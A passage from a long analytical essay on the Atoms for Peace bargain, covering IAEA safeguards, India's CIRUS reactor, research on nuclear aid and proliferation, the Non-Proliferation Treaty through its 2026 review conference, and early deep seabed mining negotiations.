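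As Fischer recounts, staff of the US Atomic Energy Commission studied the problem in detail in 1956. They considered "spiking" nuclear material with a strong source of radiation so that inspectors could track it, but this proved unworkable. A task force estimated that monitoring one moderate-sized chemical plant would take forty full-time inspectors. John Hall, who ran the commission's international division, then asked whether the United States should withdraw its offer. He decided that it should not, because Eisenhower would lose face and other suppliers who worried less about diversion would take over the business.

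Twelve countries drafted the agency's statute in Washington between February and April 1956, and India tried to narrow the safeguards. With France's support, it opposed applying them to natural uranium, which it planned to use in its CIRUS reactor. It also objected to extending safeguards to each later generation of material, which would put plutonium made from inspected uranium under inspection too. Its delegates argued that under this rule, a country that accepted help at the start would never be free of inspectors.

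Opponents of inspection reasonably complained that it would fall on countries that needed help, while those with their own uranium and industry escaped it. The nuclear powers did not have to submit their own plants. Several developing countries called the proposals a form of neo-colonialism. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's atomic programme, objected to a clause that would let the agency require states to deposit surplus plutonium with it. He said this would allow "23 gentlemen in Vienna" to dominate the countries they helped.

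The United States, Britain and Canada defeated most of these attempts. The statute gave inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that the safeguards covered. But a state had to accept safeguards only if it received help through the agency, or if it or its supplier asked for them. The IAEA began on these terms in July 1957.

Most suppliers then bypassed it. Members of the US Congress preferred direct deals with friendly countries because they could choose the recipient and apply American inspection. Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954 to permit such cooperation. The United States had made agreements with 37 countries when another government paper in the ICAAD collection was written, and with 42 by the end of 1959, according to Fischer. The Soviet Union had 26 by 1968. It did not require inspection, but it insisted that recipients return their used fuel, which contains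 the plutonium. This was a useful precaution because it removed the dangerous material instead of relying on recipients to leave it alone. India made no commitment to return the used fuel from CIRUS.

### CIRUS, from gift to explosion

Canada agreed in 1956 to supply India with a research reactor as foreign aid. The United States supplied heavy water, which contains a heavier isotope of hydrogen. The reactor was called CIRUS, a name that combines the initials of Canada, India and the United States with "reactor" or, in some accounts, "utility services". It started up in July 1960 at Trombay, near Bombay, with a thermal output of 40 megawatts. Scientists used its neutrons to run experiments, test materials and make radioactive isotopes, and it generated no electricity.

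A reactor of this type makes plutonium whether or not its operators want any. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which can. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases neutrons. Some of these split other uranium-235 nuclei and keep the reactor running, while uranium-238 nuclei absorb others. A uranium-238 nucleus that absorbs a neutron becomes uranium-239, then neptunium-239 and, usually within days, plutonium-239, which can fuel a bomb.

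Heavy water makes this possible without an enrichment plant. Neutrons must slow down to split uranium-235 efficiently, and heavy water slows them while absorbing very few. A heavy-water reactor can therefore run on natural uranium, which India could produce for itself.

As a rule of thumb, a natural-uranium reactor makes about one gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it produces over a day. Running at full power for 250 days, CIRUS would produce 10,000 megawatt-days of heat and roughly 10 kilograms of plutonium. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kilograms. The reactor did not always run that well, but over a decade it could produce enough for several bombs.

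The plutonium in used fuel is mixed with uranium and intensely radioactive waste. Separating it, which is called reprocessing, is difficult because of the radiation, but ordinary chemistry can do it because plutonium and uranium are different elements. India built a reprocessing plant at Trombay, which began work in the mid-1960s. The method was no longer secret, because France had published it at a 1955 UN conference in Geneva, held at American suggestion. Fischer describes an atmosphere of "competitive declassification", with governments trying to outdo one another in openness.

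Under the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, only the international authority could have run a reactor that made as much plutonium as CIRUS did, even if its owner called it a research reactor.

India had promised both suppliers to use what they provided only for peaceful purposes. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a plutonium device underground in the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosive. The claim was self-serving, though not as absurd as it may sound now. American scientists had spent years studying nuclear explosions as a way to dig canals and release natural gas. The 1956 agreements did not define "peaceful" or exclude explosions.

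In 1971, before the test, Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned Indira Gandhi that Canada would reconsider its nuclear cooperation if India used material from Canadian-supplied reactors in an explosion. Mrs Gandhi did not accept this reading of the agreement. By then Canada had little leverage over CIRUS, because the reactor was running, India could make the fuel, and the agency's inspectors had no right to follow the plutonium. Canada suspended its nuclear aid after the test and ended it permanently in 1976. This hurt India's power programme, but Canada could not take back the plutonium or what Indian engineers had learned.

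Inspection alone would not have solved this. An inspector could have reported that India was separating plutonium, but that was lawful, and India could have said the plutonium was for future reactors. A firmer agreement would have banned all explosions, required India to send its used fuel abroad, and cut off something India still needed if it refused to comply. Bhabha and his colleagues might have rejected the reactor on those terms.

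### Would the technology have spread anyway?

India's first nuclear device used plutonium from the CIRUS reactor, but India had its own reasons to want a bomb. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested a bomb two years later. India also had capable scientists, its own uranium and a government willing to pay for a large atomic programme. Without CIRUS, it could probably have built a comparable reactor, but later and at greater cost. A delay of several years would still have mattered, since governments and rivalries can change in that time.

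Fischer makes the best general defence of Atoms for Peace. Secrecy had already failed against the Soviet Union and Britain, and more countries were acquiring the knowledge. The United States could slow the spread but not stop it, so it made sense to lead the nuclear trade and attach conditions. In the long run, he argues, states decided whether to build bombs based on their security needs, not on what suppliers had sold them. Fischer spent much of his career at the agency this policy created and may have judged the policy kindly, but he also quotes the British writer Leonard Beaton, who remarked in 1966 that "only a social psychologist" could explain why nuclear powers spread the industry behind their weapons.

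Roberts (2019), in *AI for Peace*, concedes that India and Pakistan used technology from the programme in their early weapons work, but argues that the programme made the world safer by preparing the way for inspections. At the 1956 conference, Thailand proposed a clause in the statute that would let a state invite safeguards on any of its own nuclear activities. Some delegates thought this naive because they could not imagine a government volunteering. The clause proved valuable later, when it gave the agency a legal basis for inspecting states that joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT).

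Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, and her co-author conclude that Atoms for Peace helped build institutions and norms but sped up proliferation in some cases. Carl Robichaud writes in Asterisk that nuclear trade accelerated the spread of plants able to make bomb fuel, yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, while about two dozen keep some ability to build them as a hedge. So most countries that could have used civil technology for a bomb chose not to. We cannot tell from this count how many of the nine would have succeeded without help, or how much longer they would have needed.

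### The statistical dispute

Political scientists have tried to answer that by comparing many countries over many years. For each country and year, they record whether the country had received nuclear help and whether it started or completed a weapons programme. They then use regression to estimate how much one factor matters when others, such as wealth or military rivalry, stay the same. Their results differ partly because they measure different forms of help.

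In *Spreading Temptation* (2009) and the book *Atomic Assistance* (2012), Matthew Fuhrmann examines more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civil nuclear cooperation. He finds that countries with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to build a bomb, especially if they also faced military threats. He does not assume that recipients lied, because a government may accept a reactor in good faith and find years later that it has a dangerous neighbour, trained nuclear engineers and a cheaper route to a bomb than before. By his account, most countries that began a weapons programme had already received civil aid. The exceptions were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which began before much aid was available.

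Matthew Kroenig, in *Importing the Bomb* (2009) and *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), attributes the danger to a much narrower class of transfers, which he calls sensitive assistance. It covers help with bomb design, supplies of weapon-grade material, and help building enrichment or reprocessing plants. He finds that countries receiving such help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. A clear example is France, which provided Israel with the Dimona reactor and reprocessing technology after the Suez crisis of 1956. Francis Perrin, who headed the French atomic energy commission's scientific work, said thirty years later that "we knew the plutonium could be used for a bomb", though he added that plutonium also had peaceful uses.

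In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow examined the IAEA's own technical aid, which the agency gives partly as a reward for staying within the rules. They found that since 1972, countries that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel) were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This suggests that even a body devoted to safeguards may reward the wrong countries.

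Nicholas Miller reaches a different conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He compares countries with and without nuclear power programmes from 1954 to 2000 and finds that those with programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire the bomb. Only five countries pursued weapons while they had such a programme: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Miller accepts that nuclear power increases a country's technical ability to build a bomb, but argues that it also draws the attention of foreign intelligence services and makes the country more vulnerable to sanctions, since its power stations may depend on imported fuel and parts.

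These findings conflict less than they seem to. CIRUS and Dimona were research reactors, so a study of power programmes would not capture the danger they posed. A country can run a safe power programme on imported fuel and also have a dangerous research reactor.

The harder problem for all four is selection. Countries do not receive nuclear help at random. They ask for it, and some ask because they already want a bomb. An invented example shows how much this can distort a comparison. Suppose that 20 out of 100 countries secretly want the bomb, and half of those 20 will start a weapons programme whatever happens. None of the other 80 will. Aid has no effect at all, but countries that want the bomb are keener to get it:

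| | Receive aid | Start a weapons programme | Receive no aid | Start a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want the bomb | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Do not want it | 24 | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 8 (20 per cent) | 60 | 2 (3 per cent) |

A researcher who saw only the totals would conclude that aid made a weapons programme six times as likely. Controlling for wealth and military threats helps, because both influence what governments want, but researchers can't fully observe what a government secretly intends.

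Selection probably inflates Fuhrmann's result, because a threatened government may sign civil agreements to prepare for a bomb it already wants. But some suppliers refuse countries they suspect of wanting one, which biases the result downward. Selection is a more serious problem when Kroenig's findings are used as evidence about intentions, since France helped Israel because both governments knew what the help might be for. His claim that such help makes success more likely is easier to defend, because a country without a reprocessing plant has to build one or obtain plutonium elsewhere. But suppliers may still choose recipients that would have succeeded anyway.

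Brown and Kaplow face another form of the problem, because governments propose the projects for which they want IAEA help. A government with military ambitions has good reason to ask for help with the fuel cycle, so the aid may be a symptom of those ambitions rather than their cause. Miller's study probably has the opposite bias. Countries that order foreign power stations tend to have close ties with the suppliers, and some also have American protection. They may therefore have less reason to want a bomb, which could hide a real increase in danger from the technology.

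There are also few cases to study, since only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled its own. Scholars disagree about when some programmes began, and moving India's starting date by a few years can put it before or after an important transfer. A large percentage increase in such a rare event may therefore represent only a handful of countries, so it is not a precise measure of a reactor's effect.

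On balance, the evidence of danger is strong for plants that produce or separate bomb material and much weaker for nuclear power in general. This agrees with the physics and with the Indian case. The critics are therefore right about part of what Atoms for Peace offered but not all of it, since radioactive isotopes for hospitals did not bring anyone much closer to a bomb.

### The electricity that was promised

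Eisenhower told the General Assembly that the ability to generate peaceful atomic power was already proved and "here today". In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter" for the next generation. Bhabha told the 1955 Geneva conference that scientists would learn to control nuclear fusion within two decades, which would permanently solve the world's energy problems. Fischer writes that nuclear energy looked to scientists in poorer countries like a short cut to the prosperity of the industrial world.

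Commercial nuclear power did not begin until the 1960s. Demand rose after the oil crisis of 1973, but by the early 1980s orders in most Western countries had fallen sharply, and after the Chernobyl accident in 1986 they fell almost to zero. Nuclear power supplied about 17 per cent of the world's electricity at its peak in the mid-1990s and supplies about 9 per cent now. It has never been too cheap to meter, because although the fuel costs little, the power stations are expensive and take years to build, so a country has to borrow heavily long before it sells any electricity.

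This was especially difficult for the "power-starved" countries Eisenhower had in mind. Manufacturers built ever larger reactors to lower the cost per unit of power, but many poor countries had small electricity grids. If one reactor supplies a large part of a country's grid, its shutdown can black out the country. Most of the grids that could take a big reactor were in countries already industrialising.

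A few recipients did very well. South Korea began with an American research reactor and now exports reactors and gets about 30 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power. India had one of the most ambitious programmes in the developing world, but it gets only about 3 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power.

The IAEA itself delivered almost no electricity. It arranged the supply of power reactors to only two countries, Mexico and Yugoslavia, and Fischer calls its part in these deals a formality because the plants went directly from the manufacturer to the buyer. Most of its aid was training, equipment and small projects that used isotopes and radiation, for example to treat disease or control insect pests. By 1996 the agency was spending about $63 million a year on technical cooperation. This work was useful, but it was much less than the energy revolution governments had expected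 when they joined.

The benefits that could help with a bomb also came first. Training and research reactors arrived within a few years, while large amounts of electricity came decades later, if at all. When India carried out its test in 1974, it had been running CIRUS for fourteen years but getting electricity from its first nuclear power station, at Tarapur, for only five.

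## The view that the bargain worked with states that were not rivals: the Non-Proliferation Treaty

India could call its 1974 explosion peaceful because its agreements with Canada and the United States did not rule out explosions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had closed that gap in 1970, but only for states that joined, and India did not. Almost every other country eventually joined. Few of them wanted a bomb as badly as Stalin did in 1946, so a share in atomic technology should have secured restraint here if it ever did.

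### The exchange, article by article

The treaty has two classes of member. The nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state, however advanced its industry. Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states may not give nuclear weapons to anyone. Five other articles contain the rest of the exchange.

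| Article | Who gives | What they give | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | Non-nuclear states | They will not make or acquire nuclear weapons or any other nuclear explosive. | Very little |
| III | Non-nuclear states | They accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. | How inspectors would find material that a state hides |
| IV | All members, but in practice those with the technology | They respect every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and join in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. | Amounts, prices, dates, and whether the right includes making fuel |
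| V | Nuclear-weapon states | They share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions and charge nothing for the research behind them. | The international agreement that would put this into effect |
| VI | All members, but in practice the nuclear-weapon states | They negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and to disarm. | Any deadline |

Article III went well beyond the rules of 1956 by requiring members to open all their peaceful nuclear material to inspection, whoever had supplied it. A member therefore could not have done what India did with CIRUS. But inspectors mostly checked what governments chose to declare. Iraq, a member, ran a secret weapons programme that came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then wrote an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but states may decline it.

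The restraint was definite and began as soon as a state joined, while the promised benefits had no set amounts or dates. Recipients kept some leverage. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and the treaty originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely and so gave up the chance to bargain over its renewal.

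The first American and Soviet drafts, written in 1965, dealt with the spread of weapons and offered nothing in return. Mexico and other non-nuclear states pressed for firmer promises on technology and disarmament, and the two superpowers added most of them in the winter of 1967 to 1968. These states evidently cared about the benefits, but that does not show that they would have built bombs without them.

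### The defenders' case

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. He was relying on a secret study by his Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara. Robichaud recounts in Asterisk that the study named eight states that might acquire the bomb within ten years. Four of them (China, Israel, India and South Africa) eventually did, and each was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the time. The other four (Sweden, Australia, West Germany and Japan) did not, and all had joined the treaty by 1976.

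The treaty's membership has grown from 46 states at the start to 191. Nephew and Bowen (2025), in *Updating the ‘Atoms for Peace’ bargain for the new nuclear age*, take this growth as a sign that non-nuclear states judged the exchange worthwhile. They add that no state has developed nuclear weapons while a member, although North Korea separated plutonium as a member and left before its first test. Defenders also argue that civilian aid gave governments a reason to join and stay. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, write that this aid appears to have been an important factor for Egypt and Ukraine. They put the number of countries able to build a bomb at about forty.

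Kennedy's forecast is a poor baseline, however, because forecasters in those years tended to assume that a country able to build the bomb would. The gap between 25 states and today's nine therefore reflects that mistake as well as whatever the treaty achieved. The pattern in McNamara's list is also weak evidence, because a government set on having a bomb would avoid signing a promise not to build one. Most of the 191 members never had the means or a serious wish to build one, so they gave up little by signing.

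### The benefit that never arrived

Article V is the closest the nuclear record comes to a controlled test of a broken promise. In the 1960s many engineers believed that nuclear explosions would dig harbours and canals more cheaply than machines could. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a programme for this, called Plowshare, and in 1964 the Commission published expected charges of $350,000 for a 10-kiloton explosion and $600,000 for a 2-megaton one. Non-nuclear states did not want to give up this tool, but nobody could design a peaceful nuclear explosive that would not also serve as a bomb.

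The drafters' solution was to share the benefits of nuclear explosions but not the devices. A nuclear-weapon state would bring the explosive to the customer's site, keep custody of it and set it off. The customer would get a canal without learning anything about building bombs. This design was much safer than giving India a reactor that made plutonium.

The technology disappointed almost everyone. An American test in Nevada in 1962 made a crater about 390 metres wide but spread radioactive dust across several states. Explosions meant to release natural gas left the gas slightly radioactive, and no company sold it to the public. The United States ended Plowshare in 1977. The Soviet Union continued until 1988, setting off more than 120 such explosions for purposes such as putting out burning gas wells and creating underground storage. Members never concluded the agreement that Article V called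 for, and no non-nuclear member ever received a peaceful explosion. In 2000 the members agreed to interpret the article in light of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones, but has not come into force.

This failure does not seem to have weakened any member's restraint, since none left the treaty or started a weapons programme because of it. India, Argentina and Brazil did care about peaceful explosions, but they wanted the right to carry out their own and had refused to join the treaty from the start. Argentina and Brazil renounced such explosions in a joint agreement in 1991, after they had ended their military rivalry and returned to civilian government.

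Article V shows that a promised benefit can vanish without damage when the recipients have other reasons to hold back. That does not mean recipients do not mind broken promises, since the nuclear-weapon states had little of value to withhold. If American companies had been digging profitable canals with nuclear explosives while Washington refused to do the same for Mexico, the reaction might have been quite different.

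### Whether the benefits caused the restraint

For the treaty's first two decades, non-members could often get civil nuclear technology too, which suggests that access to it was not the main reason for joining. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil, which had refused to sign, up to eight power reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology, a more generous package than most members could have obtained. The main exporters, who coordinate their rules in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, did not agree until 1992 to require inspection of all of a customer's nuclear material as a condition of major sales. In 2008 they made an exception for India, which still had not joined the treaty and had tested several nuclear bombs by then.

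Egypt's history also makes the benefits look less important than the bargain's defenders suggest. Egypt ratified the treaty in 1981, hoping to buy power reactors, and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States the same year, but the reactors did not follow. Egypt has remained a member for 45 years even though its first nuclear power station, which Russia is building at El Dabaa, is still unfinished. It had reasons for restraint unrelated to electricity, since it had made peace with Israel in 1979 and was receiving large amounts of American aid.

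Sweden is better evidence that the benefits mattered. It was neutral, so no ally's nuclear weapons protected it, and it had worked seriously on a bomb since the 1940s. The historian Thomas Jonter argues that American cooperation helped to slow the programme. Swedish engineers had planned heavy-water reactors, the same type as CIRUS, that would run on Swedish uranium. American fuel and reactor technology were cheaper, but Sweden had to promise to use them only for peaceful purposes. As the civil industry moved towards American designs, a bomb would have needed a separate and more expensive programme. But the government was already losing interest in a bomb. Many politicians and voters opposed it, and some officers came to think the money would be better spent on conventional forces.

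### Protection and the threat of losing it

West Germany had more reason than Sweden to want nuclear weapons. It bordered the Soviet bloc, had a strong nuclear industry, and doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Hamburg. In 1954 it had promised not to make nuclear weapons on its own soil, but that promise left it free to seek them in other ways, and in 1957 and 1958 its government discussed working on them jointly with France and Italy.

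The political scientist Gene Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), argues that American protection alone was not enough to keep allies from seeking nuclear weapons, because an ally that doubts its protector has a reason to arm. In his account, the United States also threatened to withdraw its protection, and West Germany gave way because it depended on American troops and could not replace them quickly. It signed the treaty in 1969 and ratified it in 1975. One can object that German leaders had other reasons to hold back, including public opposition and the danger of provoking Moscow, so the threat may have mattered less than Gerzhoy thinks.

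On Gerzhoy's account, civil technology hardly mattered as a reward because West Germany already had it. But officials in Bonn feared that international inspectors would pass industrial secrets to competitors, and they bargained hard over how inspections would work. For an industrial country, Article IV had some value as an assurance that restraint would not damage its industry, but it was not a gift of new technology.

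Alliances cannot account for every case, and Nicholas Miller offers a broader explanation in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). Sanctions have a poor record of stopping weapons programmes already under way. Miller argues that this record is misleading because the governments that would suffer most from sanctions avoid starting a programme. American laws of the late 1970s made the threat credible. He finds that afterwards only states with few economic and security ties to the United States began new programmes, and such states are hard to punish.

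In South Korea, one of his cases, the effect of a benefit is unusually easy to separate from that of a threat. South Korea ratified the treaty in April 1975, partly because Canada would not otherwise sell it a reactor. But the reactor deal did not lead it to give up its secret weapons programme or its attempt to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials then warned that South Korea was risking the financing of its next nuclear power station and its wider relationship with the United States, including security ties. It cancelled the French plant in January 1976.

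If Miller is right, benefits influence a country's behaviour mainly once it depends on them and can lose them. His evidence does not fully separate this effect from alliance pressure, because the countries that relied most on American trade and finance often relied on American troops too.

### The two superpowers acting together

Sanctions and alliances do less to restrain a state that can turn to another great power. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), interpret the treaty as an arrangement between Washington and Moscow to keep the number of nuclear states small and to enforce that limit jointly. The negotiations fit that reading. The United States had considered a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles and partly crewed by West Germans. It dropped the idea by the end of 1966, which removed the main Soviet objection to a treaty. In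 1967 the West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, complained of "atomic complicity" between the two superpowers.

The superpowers then dealt largely with their own allies, with the Soviet Union suppressing nuclear ambitions in the Warsaw Pact and the United States pressing its allies to give up theirs. The two could also cooperate against a state in neither camp. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. Western governments protested, and South Africa abandoned the test. But it went on to build six bombs, so joint pressure did not always work against a government that felt isolated and threatened.

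Under this explanation, small benefits were enough because the superpowers were not outbidding each other for nuclear clients. The promises in Articles IV to VI made the arrangement easier to accept, and governments could defend them at home as a fair exchange.

An example with invented numbers shows how these explanations fit together. Suppose a government values a bomb at 100 and a programme would cost 60, for a net gain of 40. An offer of civil technology worth 15 would not change its decision. If an ally's protection cuts the bomb's value to 70, the net gain falls to 10 and the same offer is enough. If the threat of sanctions then raises the cost to 80, the government would hold back even without the offer. The offer changes the decision only for governments that are already nearly indifferent.

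Some governments were probably like that, and Sweden may have been one. The question hardly arose for most members, because they had either no dangerous enemy or no means of building a bomb. Robichaud thinks a shared norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may matter more than guarantees, controls or sanctions. Such a norm is hard to measure, but the promised benefits may have helped it grow by making the treaty look less like an order from powerful states.

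### The bargain in 2026

The bargain no longer looks as fair as it did. The dispute over Article IV is about enrichment and reprocessing, which can supply fuel for power stations or for bombs. The treaty bans neither, so a member can come very close to a weapon without violating it. Henry Sokolski and Sharon Squassoni argue in *Actually, the NPT Doesn’t Guarantee a Right to Make Nuclear Fuel*, published by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, that the treaty does not grant a right to either, and that some countries tried and failed to write one into the text. They concede that senior officials under George W. Bush and Barack Obama said Iran had such a right. Many non-nuclear states see the exporters' restrictions as the work of a cartel, and Nephew and Bowen call this feeling "arguably justified".

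The complaint about Article VI is that the nuclear-weapon states are not negotiating disarmament. The world's arsenals have shrunk greatly since the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union alone had about 57,000 weapons. But nine countries still held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute count reported in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. In PassBlue's *Will the NPT Review End Successfully* (2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said that nobody was negotiating on disarmament and that all five nuclear-weapon states were heading in the wrong direction.

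Members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and their conference in New York ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. It was the first time three conferences in a row had failed, according to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026). The immediate cause was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the American delegation insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites, which were under IAEA safeguards. Iran had not let inspectors into the sites the United States bombed in June 2025.

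The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about almost everything, yet they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the passages removed or weakened included criticism of the growth of arsenals and references to a successor to New START and a halt to making fissile material. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, told these states that they were wrong to expect others to keep their promises regardless.

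The record so far gives her warning limited support. Non-nuclear states have complained about Article VI for half a century, and North Korea is the only member to have announced its withdrawal. Changes in security look more dangerous to the treaty. A Belfer Center task force warned in 2025 that doubts about American commitments could lead allies to reconsider their rejection of nuclear weapons. In April 2026 President Trump threatened to destroy Iran's "civilization". *Taking a sledgehammer to the nuclear nonproliferation regime* (von Hippel and Mousavian, 2026) argues that any country facing such a threat would want a deterrent of its own. According to a Quincy Institute study, superpower cooperation has also broken down, but it could revive because the great powers still have an interest in it. American commitments and superpower cooperation mattered most in the West German and South Korean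 cases, and a larger supply of civil technology would not replace them.

### Paying states to give up fuel-making

Unlike the original bargain, recent proposals would reward a state for giving up enrichment and reprocessing as well as the bomb. Their model is the agreement that the United Arab Emirates signed with the United States in 2009, in which the Emirates accepted the Additional Protocol and renounced both technologies in return for access to American nuclear supplies. The country then bought four South Korean reactors, which now produce about a quarter of its electricity. This is probably the clearest success in trading technology for restraint, though the Emirates had no enrichment plant to close and also wanted to show that a modern nuclear programme could do without one.

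Taiwan accepted similar terms, but it depends on the United States for protection against China. Volpe (2017) points out in *Atomic Inducements* that Vietnam, Jordan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia would not accept them. He argues that such offers are likely to work only at the earliest stage, before a country has built facilities that are expensive to give up. They also risk creating moral hazard, meaning that a country might show an interest in enrichment to be rewarded for dropping it.

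Nephew and Bowen suggest four rewards:

- The US Department of Energy could lend up to 85 per cent of the cost of a limited amount of reactor capacity, perhaps 2,000 to 5,000 megawatts, to a country that agrees not to host either kind of plant.
- The World Bank, which recently dropped its policy against nuclear power, could support reactors only in countries with an Additional Protocol, and might also take account of a promise to buy fuel services abroad.
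- The United States, Britain and France could jointly guarantee enrichment and reprocessing at market prices to countries that legally bind themselves to do without.
- The United States could approve fuel exports for decades at a time, so that customers would not need a new licence for each refuelling.

The loan is the most valuable of these. If we assume reactors cost $6,000 per kilowatt, 2,000 megawatts would cost $12 billion, of which the loan could cover $10.2 billion. An interest rate two percentage points below the market's would save the borrower about $200 million in the first year. The fuel guarantee is probably better designed, because several suppliers back it and the country would lose it if it started enriching uranium.

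The United States may no longer be able to make such offers attractive. Its two newest reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost more than twice as much as planned and took more than twice as long. Russia and China lend on easier terms and ask for less in return. Since 2009, every new American nuclear cooperation agreement has required the Additional Protocol, but only the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan have given up making fuel.

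The Emirates also made clear that its promise would hold only if no other state in the region won recognition for the same technology. Mintz and Sharp (2026) write in *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks* that the Trump administration demands that Iran enrich no uranium at all while it appears to tolerate the spread of enrichment elsewhere. If one of the Emirates' neighbours obtained an enrichment plant with American approval, the Emirates would have grounds to ask for the same, even though its own reactors were running and its fuel was arriving on time.

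## The view that the wealth was too distant: minerals of the deep seabed

The Emirates got four working reactors in return for their promise. The countries that asked in the 1960s for a share of the deep seabed's minerals have received almost no money in nearly sixty years, because nobody has mined those minerals commercially.

The seabed negotiations are a good test of whether wealth can be too distant to motivate restraint, because governments bargained from 1967 to 1982 over an industry that did not exist.

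### The wealth that people expected

Manganese nodules are dark lumps, often the size of a potato, that lie loose on the ocean floor, mostly four to six kilometres down. They grow over millions of years as metals settle out of the water around a small core, such as a shark's tooth. Besides manganese, they contain nickel, copper and cobalt.

Scientists on the *Challenger* expedition found nodules in the 1870s, but industry ignored them for about eighty years. *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining* (Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne, 2002) traces the commercial interest to a cobalt-rich sample brought up near Tahiti in 1957. John Mero, an American mining engineer, then wrote a report that circulated widely among mining companies. In 1965 he published a book estimating that the whole Pacific floor held 14.7 billion tons of nickel and 7.9 billion tons of copper. That much nickel would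 last the world about 4,000 years at the present rate of production.

Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, used Mero's figures in a speech on 1 November 1967. He warned that a few advanced countries might seize the ocean floor and station weapons there. He wanted the General Assembly to declare it a common heritage of mankind and set up an agency to control all activity there "as a trustee for all countries". He did not want the UN itself to run the scheme, because he doubted that countries able to mine would accept a body in which small states had the same vote as the United States or the Soviet Union.

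Pardo also estimated that if governments set up the agency in 1970, it could be taking in about $6 billion a year by 1975 and have at least $5 billion left for poor countries after expenses. Much of this income would have come from oil and gas, because he assumed that national control would end close to the shore.

The proposal was less offensive to rich countries than it may now seem. In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson had said that the ocean floor must remain "the legacy of all human beings". In May 1970 President Richard Nixon proposed that states give up their claims to seabed resources below a depth of 200 metres and pay substantial royalties towards the development of poor countries. But most coastal states, including poor ones, preferred to control their own offshore oil. The 1982 convention gave each of them the resources out to 200 nautical miles, and further where the continental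 shelf extends beyond that. Coastal states therefore gained the most valuable part of Pardo's common heritage, leaving mainly nodules.

Governments also knew early on that mining the nodules might not be profitable. In February 1968 the UN Secretary-General, U Thant, reported that most people in the business thought the nodules' potential was highly uncertain and likely to stay so for years, "if not for one or two decades".

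### Asking for restraint before there was a mine

The first votes did not split neatly between rich and poor countries. In 1968 a UN committee asked for a study of what international machinery the seabed might need. The Soviet bloc voted against, and its delegate said a supranational system would serve "international imperialist monopolies". The United States, Britain and France abstained, and the British delegate called the request premature.

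The first sponsors of the moratorium resolution of December 1969 were Ceylon, Ecuador, Guatemala, Kuwait, Mauritania and Mexico, none of which could mine the deep ocean. The resolution passed, but most of the industrialised states it was meant to restrain, including the United States, opposed it. An American delegate told the committee that the prohibition had no binding legal effect.

A year later the General Assembly adopted a Declaration of Principles by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. It called the seabed the common heritage of mankind and said that nobody could acquire rights there "incompatible with the international regime to be established". No such regime existed yet, and governments disagreed about what this wording meant in the meantime. The Group of 77, the developing countries' negotiating bloc at the UN, held that it ruled out mining until there was a treaty. The United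 States held that mining was a reasonable use of the high seas and remained lawful. Both sides were still repeating these positions in 1978, according to Nandan and colleagues.

### The bargain of 1982

When treaty talks began, the industrialised states wanted an international office that would do little more than license companies. The Group of 77 wanted the Seabed Authority to do all the mining itself, through its own company, the Enterprise. In April 1976 the American Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, proposed that private companies and the Enterprise mine side by side, and later that year he offered to help finance the Enterprise. The convention followed his plan, but Part XI and its annexes added conditions that mining companies would have had to meet.

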